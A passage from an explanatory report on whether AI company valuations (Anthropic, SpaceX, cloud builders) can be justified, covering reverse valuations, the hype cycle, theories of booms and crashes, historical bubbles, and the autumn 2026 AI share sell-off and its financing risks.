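Most published reverse valuations of Anthropic used the $2 trillion figure that investors were discussing in the summer. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, gives the fullest set of assumptions. His slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) cover both Anthropic and AI companies as a group. The trading platform Webull quotes a calculation by the analyst Chan Ahn, who assumed that investors would pay 25 times free cash flow (cash left after investment) at the end of the forecast. *The AI Industry Is Losing*, a June 2026 post in Ed Zitron's newsletter, includes an estimate for the large cloud companies.

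| Estimate | Date | What the revenue must justify | Assumptions | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran | August 2026 | Anthropic at $2 trillion | 30% operating margin after tax, 10% cost of capital | $1.2 trillion a year in ten years, or nearly $2 trillion in fifteen |
| Ahn, via Webull | Second half of 2026 | Anthropic at $2 trillion | 25% cash margin, 10% return | $725 billion in 2036, or $950 billion with a 13% return |
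| Damodaran | August 2026 | All AI companies at $5 trillion | 20% operating margin | $5 trillion a year in ten years, or over $8 trillion in fifteen |
| *The AI Industry Is Losing* | June 2026 | Cloud companies' capital spending | None given | At least $2 trillion of new revenue by 2030 |

Damodaran and Ahn value Anthropic differently mainly because they expect investors to pay different multiples of profit at the end of their forecasts. Damodaran's results imply about 14 times after-tax operating profit, which makes sense for a company that has stopped growing quickly. Ahn uses 25 times, which assumes that buyers in 2036 will still expect plenty of growth. Neither multiple is a mistake, but a reader who sees only the headline valuations might think the gap reflects a disagreement about AI.

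The estimates for the industry also measure two different things. Damodaran estimates what would justify the companies' market value, much of which has nothing to do with money already spent. Zitron's newsletter estimates what it would take to recover the money spent on data centres. Zitron doesn't show how he reached $2 trillion, but a rough calculation can test it. According to Duprey, investors expect AI capital spending of $845 billion in 2026 and close to $1.4 trillion in 2027. If the equipment lasts five years, its owners want a 10% return, and running costs take half of revenue, those two years of spending would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasted ten years, as buildings and power connections easily do, they would need about $730 billion a year.

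If spending then stayed at the 2027 level through 2030, the revenue needed once all the equipment was running would be $2.1 trillion a year for equipment that lasts ten years and $3.4 trillion for equipment that lasts five. So $2 trillion is not extreme, provided building continues at that pace. Some of the return will come from better advertising and search. The builders can cut their plans if there are too few customers, which would reduce the revenue needed in later years but not the revenue needed for what they have already built.

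Damodaran's $5 trillion is harder to reach. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year and would be near $180 trillion in 2036 if it grew 4% a year in money terms. If AI saved 0.7% of costs over ten years, as Acemoglu estimates, the savings would then be worth about $1.3 trillion a year worldwide. Savings in the two more optimistic scenarios based on software, 2.4% and 6.8%, would be worth about $4.3 trillion and $12 trillion. Customers won't pay more for AI than it saves them, at least not for long, so these savings could not support $5 trillion of revenue in the first two cases. In the third, customers would have to pay about two-fifths of their savings to AI companies. New products could add to these totals, but $5 trillion of revenue still requires AI's savings to be near the top of the range of economists' estimates and the companies selling it to keep much of the benefit.

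### SpaceX's trillions

SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion, according to *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026). Elon Musk promised $1 trillion in yearly revenue before the end of the decade. That is about twice Google's current total revenue, and close to what Damodaran thinks Anthropic would need ten years from now to justify a $2 trillion valuation.

Investors don't seem to have taken the promise at face value. Under the assumptions of the Anthropic example, a company with $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2030 would be worth $6.25 trillion then and about $4.1 trillion in June 2026. Buyers paid less than half of the June 2026 value, so they either doubted the revenue or expected thin profits from it. A company's value depends heavily on its margin as well as its revenue, and at a margin of 11% the same revenue would make the company worth roughly what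 they paid.

The company also put its potential AI sales at $26.5 trillion, which Landymore notes is more than China's yearly output. Such a number makes sense only as a total addressable market, meaning everything that all possible customers might spend with all possible sellers. Bankers had produced a similar figure of $22 trillion for xAI, SpaceX's AI business, and Damodaran called the figure "more hallucination than estimate".

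Wages are the most obvious source of so much money. Workers receive a little over half of world output, or roughly $62 trillion a year, so $26.5 trillion is more than two-fifths of all pay. Employers would also want AI to cost less than the workers it replaced. If it cost half as much, sales of $26.5 trillion would mean replacing work that now earns people $53 trillion, most of the paid work in the world. Sales could reach that figure if AI made the economy several times larger and customers bought things that nobody sells today. But SpaceX's shareholders would then have to wait a long time for those sales, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in thirty years is worth less than six cents today.

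### The case that prices are reasonable

People who think Anthropic's shares are fairly priced can point out that its revenue has outgrown even an optimistic forecast. In January 2026 the investment firm Coatue predicted that the company would have annualised revenue of $30 billion by the end of the year and be worth about $2 trillion in 2030, according to AllMind. Anyone who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in November would earn only about 7% a year if Coatue is right about 2030. But annualised revenue had already reached $81 billion by the end of October, and the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year had risen from under a hundred to 1,900. Investors who had insisted on a comfortable margin of safety at any point in the past two years would have missed nearly all the gains.

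A weaker argument compares Anthropic with other shares. The $2 trillion valuation that backers were hoping for in August was 43 times the revenue Anthropic had last disclosed, and Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO* that some listed AI stocks were even more expensive. This shows only that Anthropic was no worse a buy than those stocks, and all of them could be overpriced.

A small chance of enormous profits can justify a high share price. A fair price reflects the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which can be far above the most likely one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Anthropic is worth $0.4 trillion in five years, a 30% chance that it is worth $2.4 trillion and a 10% chance that it is worth $15 trillion. The average is $2.46 trillion, which is worth $1.53 trillion today when discounted at 10% a year. A buyer at $1.5 trillion would then be paying a fair price,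 even though they would most likely lose nearly three-quarters of their money.

Economics Online describes this reasoning in terms of real options, which give a company the right to do something without obliging it to. A company that could expand hugely if its next models are good enough, and stop if they aren't, is worth more than an estimate based on its most likely profits. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

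The logic is sound, but the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the $15 trillion outcome is 5% instead of 10%, and the worst outcome is five percentage points more likely, Anthropic is worth $1.07 trillion, or 30% less. To be worth $15 trillion at the earlier multiple and margin, Anthropic would need $2.4 trillion of revenue, which means doubling its revenue every year for five years. Its revenue has grown much faster than that lately, so one or two more doublings are quite believable, but the fifth would require adding $1.2 trillion in a single year.

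Anthropic has also given up part of its option to stop or to wait and see, because it could avoid only about a quarter of its spending commitments. Economics Online cites a remark by Amodei that being a year late in reaching powerful AI could bankrupt the company.

Shareholders also might not keep the profits if they came. Damodaran expects higher taxes on AI fortunes, and perhaps on AI income, along with rules that protect human jobs. Pressure for these measures would be greatest if one company were earning $600 billion a year. Anthropic might also slow its own growth. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of new models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. That may be wise, but it makes five doublings in a row less likely.

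The argument can justify one company's share price much more easily than it can justify all of them together. OpenAI's investors had valued it at about $852 billion by May, and buyers of shares in SpaceX, Google and several smaller laboratories are hoping for the same enormous profits. If those profits come from leaving competitors far behind, only one company can earn them, so the chances implied by all the share prices shouldn't add up to more than 100%. If several companies succeed together, they will compete on price, and more of the gains will go to their customers. Damodaran uses the term "big market delusion" for the general problem that each company's price can look defensible on its own, while all of them together require more revenue than the market can provide.

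## Why expectations run ahead of results

A new technology has few customers and no profits at first, so AI companies have little but forecasts to offer investors. They can raise money even though these forecasts cannot all come true, because investors who wait for proof usually pay much more for their shares. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this early stage, when nobody has shown that the technology is useful but somebody has to keep funding the work.

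### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociologists Brown and Michael study whether forecasts come true and how they affect a technology's development. The journal editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced this research. Harro van Lente, a co-author, described a sequence that recurs in many fields. Researchers first promise a result to attract money and allies. Their backers then make plans that depend on it, so the researchers have to deliver what they had only said was possible.

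Joly and Le Renard (2021) write in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that a shared promise also makes a technology look necessary and lets many separate organisations prepare for the same future. The best-known success is Moore's law, which began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chipmakers and their suppliers turned the trend into a target, and each invested on the assumption that the others would keep up. Partly because they all invested, the number kept doubling for decades, though more slowly.

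Before Anthropic listed, its expected valuation rested on a forecast of almost $200 billion of revenue in 2028. High valuations helped the company raise money and sign contracts for computing power, and its suppliers are building data centres to fulfil those contracts. Anthropic can comfortably afford the payments only if its revenue grows roughly as forecast, so both the company and its suppliers now depend on that growth.

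Money raised on a bold forecast can help the forecast come true. Anthropic can use funding to buy computing power, which lets it serve more customers and train better models. This may partly explain why its revenue has beaten expectations. Funding helps much less with forecasts about jobs and national productivity, because those depend on whether hospitals, insurers and law firms change how they work.

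Early claims for new fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology are often far out of proportion to the results, according to the Expectations Network's *About the network*. But sociologists tend to study fields that attracted a lot of hype, so their cases can't show how often ordinary forecasts go wrong.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995 the research firm Gartner has published a chart, the hype cycle, that shows how excitement about a technology rises, collapses and partly recovers. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe its five main stages:

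1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention. Usually only prototypes exist.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The media speculate about the technology, start-ups multiply and a few bold firms try expensive early products. Almost nobody else has adopted it.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Some early trials fail publicly, the media lose interest and weak suppliers merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology.
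4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Suppliers release better versions, and more firms learn where the technology is useful.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. Linden and Fenn say that a normal technology takes five to eight years to complete the cycle, while some take two decades. They also allow for many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough, "ghost" technologies stay in the trough for years, and "phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly. Linden and Fenn classed AI as a phoenix. Almost any history therefore fits the model, so it is more useful to ask how often technologies follow the standard path.

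Few technologies follow the full path of Gartner's hype cycle. In 2024, *The Economist*'s *Free exchange* column traced technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many others caught on without this rise and fall. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough of disappointment never recovered, so anyone who buys into a technology at that stage expecting a recovery will more often than not be disappointed. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) also found that Gartner's own records did not match the model well. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* concluded that the predictions had held up "not that well".

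Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center gave a kinder assessment, saying that Gartner's judgements often match those of other well-placed observers, even though its hype cycle isn't specifically based on data. That agreement is some evidence that Gartner is right about where technologies stand today, but weaker evidence for its predictions, because experts who follow the same news can make the same mistakes.

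Generative AI only partly fits the hype cycle. Gartner (2024) declared it past the peak of inflated expectations in August 2024. About 6% of US firms were using AI then, and 25% were by November 2026, though part of that rise came from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. This growth is consistent with the cycle's later "slope of enlightenment". But most of investors' enthusiasm came after Gartner's announcement. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its listing.

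Different groups can be at different points on the hype curve at the same time. In May 2025, The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* quoted a Gartner analyst who said that many bosses were sliding into the trough. Meanwhile, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company were still investing heavily in data centres. An apparent slump in use can also be misleading. Visits to AI websites dipped in the middle of 2023, but researchers quoted in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked* suspect that this was because students were on holiday.

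AI agents may now be where generative AI was in 2024. Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed them and more than 60% expect to within two years. It also expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Both could happen, since a firm can abandon one agent and keep another, but the 60% figure is probably too high. Highfill and Samuels found that when few firms used AI, firms overestimated how quickly they would adopt it.

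### Who gains from a bold forecast

Venture capitalists have good reason to prefer extreme forecasts. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth returns $30 million, so the fund triples its money. A start-up that safely doubled its $1 million wouldn't make up for the nine failures, but one with a small chance of dominating a huge market might, so founders learn to pitch that chance.

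Professional investors also lose clients if they miss a boom. Julian Robertson's hedge fund firm, Tiger Management, refused to buy dot-com shares, and clients withdrew money as prices soared. Robertson was right about the shares, but he announced the firm's closure in March 2000, the month the technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked. A manager who had bought the shares would have lost money when they fell, but so would many other managers.

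A chief executive who announces an AI strategy gets credit immediately, while the results arrive years later and are hard to measure. Consultants can sell advice on adopting AI during the excitement and on controlling it afterwards. Funk (2019), in *What's Behind Technological Hype*, blames online news and the professional incentives of people who promote innovation. He was writing about earlier forecasts of mass unemployment, before any rise in unemployment or productivity had appeared. He says hype contributed to start-ups' record losses and kept them from pursuing better designs. Sceptics have incentives too, because a moderate forecast makes a poor newsletter headline.

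Some companies go beyond optimism to AI washing, which means making false or unsupported claims about their AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their personal data to choose investments, but the regulator found that it could not do this. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

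In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

All these cases concern claims about what a product could do at the time. Forecasts are much harder to punish, because an honest forecast can fail and US law gives listed companies considerable protection if they attach suitable warnings. A company that wants to exaggerate therefore takes less legal risk if it exaggerates what its software will do by 2030 rather than what it does now.

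### Do executives mean their warnings?

AI executives also warn that their products could cause mass unemployment or human extinction. Critics consider these warnings a form of advertising. A claim that AI could do half of all entry-level office work frightens workers, but investors can also read it as an estimate of how large the market might be. Warnings can also encourage regulations that rich companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't.

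There is good evidence, however, that the worries are sincere. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on preventing AI accidents in 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 both signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did many academics who had no AI product to sell.

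Many people who profit from AI reject alarming forecasts about it, which suggests that such forecasts aren't simply good for business. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly rejected Amodei's forecast about jobs in June 2025, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a scapegoat for layoffs. All three men have a financial interest in AI, so we can't use that interest to determine which of them is right.

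Executives who were sincere early on may still turn to salesmanship later. They choose which of their beliefs to mention and to whom. Amodei's tone on jobs has changed within weeks. His call for wage insurance is only weak evidence of sincerity, because taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost. Delaying a profitable model is better evidence, because the company itself bears the cost.

The warnings are probably both sincere and useful to the companies. People who believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful have reason to expect both danger and enormous profits, and they are also the most likely to start AI companies. If a hundred engineers make honest guesses about how powerful AI will become, and the five with the highest guesses become founders, the public will hear inflated forecasts.

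### When only optimists set the price

The economist Edward Miller applied similar logic to share prices in 1977. According to Flynn's *Limited Arbitrage, Segmentation, and Investor Heterogeneity* (2003), Miller treated the market as an auction in which a limited number of shares go to whoever values them most.

Suppose ten investors value a share at $10, $20 and so on up to $100. Only three shares exist, each investor buys at most one, and nobody can bet against the shares. The investors who value the share at $100, $90 and $80 buy all three. The price is $80, the most that the third buyer will pay, although the average valuation is $55. The other seven investors think the price is too high, but they can only decline to buy.

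Now suppose the investors learn more about the company, and their valuations narrow to between $46 and $64, in steps of $2. The average is still $55, but the third-highest valuation is now $60. The price falls by a quarter even though the investors are, on average, no more pessimistic.

Short selling reduces the effect. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the two most pessimistic investors in the first example each short one share, buyers have to absorb five shares instead of three, and the price drops from $80 to $60. According to Flynn, short sellers seldom push the price all the way to the average because many funds' rules forbid short selling, borrowing shares can be expensive, and a price that is too high can rise further before it falls.

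Anthropic looks like a good candidate for Miller's model. Until November 2026 it was a private company, so sceptics had no practical way to short its shares. Its public sale then covered only about 8% of its existing shares. Professional estimates of the company's value also differ enormously. If Miller is right, the price could fall as more existing holders sell, or as a few years of public accounts bring these estimates closer together.

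The evidence for Miller's model is mixed. In *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2001), Diether, Malloy and Scherbina sorted US shares into five groups each month from 1983 to 2000 by how much analysts disagreed about profits. The group with the most disagreement returned 9.48 percentage points a year less than the group with the least, as Miller's model predicts. The effect was strongest among small companies, so it may be weaker for a company worth over a trillion dollars.

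*Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) used a different measure of disagreement and found that shares that divided opinion earned more, not less. It concluded that Miller's claim had no support. Part of the explanation may be that disagreement matters only when short selling is difficult. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* tested the two conditions together and found significant overvaluation in shares that met both. Miller's model is therefore more useful for private AI companies and new listings than for Nvidia, whose shares are easy to short.

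### A boom and bust among rational investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which everyone is rational and share prices still soar and collapse, so a boom and bust doesn't prove that investors were foolish.

In one model, nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, so companies try it on a small scale. Early results are good and share prices rise. The risk is easy to bear because a failure would hurt only a few small companies. As results keep improving, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt everyone's income and savings, so investors demand a higher return for taking that risk, which lowers the price they will pay for shares.

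Suppose a share will pay $10 next year, its payments will grow 5% a year, and investors require a return of 10%. The share is worth 10/(0.10 − 0.05), or $200. Good news about the technology then raises next year's payment to $12, but it also makes economy-wide adoption much more likely, and investors now require 13%. The share is now worth 12/(0.13 − 0.05), or $150, so shareholders have lost a quarter of their money even though the technology has done better than expected.

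People looking back notice the technologies that succeeded and see a boom followed by a bust each time. Investors at the time couldn't have predicted the bust because they did not know which technologies would succeed. This account, from Pástor and Veronesi, differs sharply from Miller's, in which optimists pay too much from the start.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, raise a serious objection. In the simpler version of the model, the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, so the required return jumps. When they let firms choose when to adopt the technology, as happens in reality, the risk rose gradually and share prices did not collapse under any reasonable assumptions.

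Gutierrez and Ready also looked for the pattern the theory requires, in which share prices fall while profits are still improving. They did not find it in the dot-com crash, when internet companies' profitability fell along with their share prices. AI companies' profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason.

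Their data end before AI shares fell in autumn 2026, while Anthropic's revenue was still growing. That fall resembles Pástor and Veronesi's account more than the dot-com crash did. But high bond yields also push share prices down, with or without a technological revolution, and a few months of prices are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### How often sharp rises end in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. To test this, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched US records since 1928 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases and counted 21 as crashes because prices then fell at least 40% from a peak within two years.

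| Rise over two years, both in total and relative to the market | US industries that crashed | Foreign industries that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

A doubling therefore makes a crash much more likely, yet Fama was right about average returns. Across the 40 cases, shares rose another 7% on average in the next year but had lost that gain by the end of the second. Some industries never crashed. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices usually kept rising first, climbing another 30% on average before they peaked. An investor who saw the danger and sold short straight away could have run out of money before prices fell.

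The figures are less reliable than 40 independent cases would make them, because many of the cases belong to the same episode. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four cases, but all were part of the dot-com boom. The 80% figure is also based on only 15 cases.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the booms that crashed with those that didn't. Crashes were more common when prices had accelerated, volatility had increased, newer companies had outperformed older ones and companies had issued a lot of new shares. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the two groups in the US data. This should worry AI investors a little, because SpaceX and Anthropic both sold large amounts of new shares in 2026, and the most popular argument for buying AI shares is that revenue is growing fast.

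### Earlier booms in AI, railways and the internet

Past booms show how differently a technology's users and its investors can fare.

| Boom | Promise | Eventual use | What funders and investors got |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 1950s–70s | Machine translation within a few years | Everyday use, about half a century later | Governments saw little benefit before they cut funding |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Software with a specialist's judgement | Niche uses | Makers of special AI computers collapsed |
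| British railways, 1840s | Fast travel and dividends of about 10% | A network that roughly tripled in seven years | Shares lost about two-thirds of their value |
| Internet and telecoms, 1990s | Shopping and communication move online | Both did, over two decades | The Nasdaq index fell 78% |

In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. One of the project's leaders suggested that machines might be translating texts across whole fields of work within five years, perhaps three. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding stopped. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had not achieved what researchers had promised, and the government withdrew support from most university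 AI research.

The sociology of expectations fits this first "AI winter" best, because researchers had used promises to win funding and officials later judged them by those promises. Theories of share prices hardly apply, because governments paid for most of the work. The officials were right that useful translation was still far off. It eventually came from programs that learned from huge collections of text instead of following rules linguists had written.

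Companies paid for more of the next boom, which was in expert systems. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. One of them, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker DEC and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and most firms had no task that suited an expert system as well as DEC's did. Linden and Fenn list expert systems among the technologies that ended up in niche uses.

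In the AI boom of the 1980s, investors in hardware did worse than many of the users. Symbolics and its rivals sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Their market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Symbolics eventually went bankrupt, while DEC could go on using XCON, its expert system for configuring computer orders. Owners of today's AI chips face a similar risk from cheaper hardware, although no ordinary computer can yet replace those chips.

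British railway investors were right about the technology. Early lines had paid dividends of about 10%, and in 1846 alone Parliament approved roughly 4,500 miles of new track, far more than the country already had. Buyers paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest as construction went on. When the companies demanded the rest, many investors had to sell other shares to raise it. New lines also competed with old ones for passengers. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value, while the network had grown from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000.

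Miller's model explains part of this fall, since the new companies issued so many shares that they soon ran out of optimists to buy them. But disappointing dividends must also have lowered the average investor's valuation, which doesn't happen in the pure version of the model. Pástor and Veronesi take their railway evidence from the United States, where railway shares fell further than others up to 1857, about when they think large-scale adoption became certain. A financial panic also struck that year, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to adoption.

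Forecasts during the dot-com and telecom boom were right about the internet but far too optimistic about how fast it would grow. In the late 1990s, executives at the telecoms company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by nearly 2,000, while doubling annually would multiply it by eight. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for demand that was many years away, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

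The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. The drop in profitability that Gutierrez and Ready found counts against Pástor and Veronesi's explanation. Miller's explanation fits better, at least in part. During 2000, lockup agreements expired at many internet companies, allowing founders and early backers to sell, so the supply of shares grew just as profits disappointed.

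Even investors who picked the right company had a long wait. Online sales grew from about 1% of US retail sales in 2000 to well over 10% now, and Amazon took the largest share. Its shares still lost more than 90% of their value after the boom, and an investor who bought at the peak in December 1999 did not break even until late 2009.

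## How disappointment could spread through the economy

An AI bust today would be harder to miss than the 1987 collapse of the makers of specialized AI computers, which few people outside the industry noticed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, with strong AI investment offsetting an energy shock from war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

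### From a missed forecast to a recession

If AI companies earn less than investors expected, their share prices could fall and raising money could become more expensive. They would then build fewer data centres, and their suppliers would lose sales. Lenders and households would take losses and cut back on lending and spending. Some of these steps are much more likely to follow than others.

Share prices react strongly to lower growth. In the reverse valuation of Anthropic, lowering the assumed growth from 42% to 25% a year nearly halved the price worth paying. Prices can also fall even when no company has missed a forecast. In mid-October 2026, chip shares dropped days after TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, reported 41% revenue growth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6%* (2026).

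When its share price falls, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion means selling about 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, but 2% of one worth $500 billion. So far this has hurt weaker companies most. ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reports that in October the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell in price, and two Australian data centre companies postponed listing their shares. But Anthropic's record share sale came two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off.

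Higher financing costs would slow construction more at some companies than at others. Google can pay for a data centre out of its advertising profits, while a company that borrows for every new site may have to stop building. Companies also usually complete half-finished sites. Spending can still fall sharply, as it did when US telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending in the three years after the dot-com crash. In November 2026, investors expected a deep cut in data-centre spending, but it had not yet happened.

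Suppliers can lose sales even if AI use keeps growing. If a cloud company with 100 data halls adds 20 in a year instead of its usual 40, its suppliers' sales halve, although its capacity still grows by 20%. Many data-centre suppliers are in Asia. ifeng reports that South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier. A slowdown in American data centres would therefore hit Korean factories quickly.

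### The autumn 2026 sell-off

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October. The losses that followed were at first concentrated in chip stocks. The PHLX Semiconductor Index had fallen 15.7% by 16 October, while the S&P 500 was 1.6% below its 6 October level on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

The fall on 5 November was much broader. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% in a day, which left it nearly 12% below its record. Nvidia fell 9%, its rival AMD fell 17%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 together lost $2.5 trillion in value, as The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports. The Dow Jones index, which has fewer technology companies, lost more than 1,800 points, or over 3%, according to Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*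 (2026).

Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. The PHLX index fell by more than 10% in two consecutive months for the first time since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The index climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). That left it nearly 30% below its 6 October level.

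### Elections, interest rates or returns?

Many traders blamed the Nasdaq's fall on the US midterm elections of 3 November. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) quotes the market strategist Michael O'Rourke, who thought the Democrats' wins, especially in races for governor, would slow data centre construction.

The timing only partly fits. More than two weeks before the vote, chip shares had already lost 15.7%, although investors may have seen the result coming. BNN Bloomberg's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that US shares as a whole had their best day in three months on 4 November, the day after the vote, but Ya Libnan reports that AI shares fell that day. This split makes sense if investors thought the result was bad for AI companies but harmless or good for others.

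The sharp drop in the shares of CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius on 5 November is harder to explain. Both companies already rent out a lot of computing power, and if states restrict new data centres, existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more. Investors may have cared more about the companies' lost expansion plans, or worried about something other than the election.

Tighter financing and doubts about returns may both have contributed to the November fall. Interest rates had been rising for months, which weighs on share prices and makes it harder for indebted companies to borrow. In October investors were already worrying about whether AI laboratories could make money, and Anthropic reported its third-quarter operating loss only days before the fall. The two problems reinforce each other, because a builder that pays more interest needs higher returns, so nobody can say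 how much each contributed.

A fall in share prices doesn't prove that earlier prices were too high. Suppose a chip company is worth $100 a share if states let data centres be built freely and $80 if they restrict them. Investors who see a 25% chance of restrictions should pay $95. If an election raises the chance to 50%, they should pay $90, which is 5.3% less. Both prices are fair, given what investors know at the time. A recovery wouldn't prove that the old prices were right either, because that can be judged only by the profits companies go on to earn.

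### What fund managers feared

Bank of America published its November survey of fund managers twelve days after the big fall. According to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), the percentage of managers holding unusually large amounts of technology stock, minus the percentage holding unusually little, fell from 37 to 12 percentage points. Only 16% of managers wanted companies to raise their capital spending, the lowest percentage since May 2020.

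The managers' main worry also changed. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that 34% named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk (an unlikely but very damaging event) in November, up from 23% in October. The share who named a disorderly rise in bond yields fell from over 30% to 13%, even though yields were still high. Asked where a serious default or other credit problem was most likely to start, 38% chose the bonds of hyperscalers (the giant technology companies that build the largest data centres) and 30% chose private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

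Yet only 3% predicted a recession. People can fear an event without expecting it, but the low figure suggests that few had prepared for one. Their funds held just 3.6% of their assets in cash. A fund with so little cash has to sell shares if many clients ask for their money back at once, which can push prices down further.

The survey is a better guide to how investors felt than to what will happen. Managers answered after prices had fallen, and they had held far more technology shares a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) notes that Reuters linked the change to worries that data centre investment would slow after the elections. The managers may therefore have been repeating the explanation in the news.

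### Who bears the risk when builders borrow

Hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres, used to pay for them mainly out of profits, so if a project failed, shareholders lost money and nobody defaulted. They increasingly need debt because their free cash flow is falling fast. According to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, they sold less than 1% of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) in 2024 and now sell 10%. A typical bond fund still has much less than a tenth of its money in AI, because it also holds many older bonds.

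In January 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated that AI-related companies also owed private credit lenders more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. It projected that this debt would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

| Source of money | Who loses first | Who could lose next |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | The company's shareholders | Suppliers, if it stops building |
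| Investment-grade bonds | The company's shareholders | Pension funds, insurers and others who own the bonds |
| Private credit | The borrower's owners | Investors in the lending fund, and banks that lent to the fund |
| A separate company that owns the data centre | Its owners, or a tenant that has guaranteed its value | People who bought its bonds |
| Loans to buy AI shares | The investor who borrowed | The bank or broker that made the loan |

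Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can keep a large project off its balance sheet, the list of what it owns and owes. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced the deal in October 2025, and it works like this:

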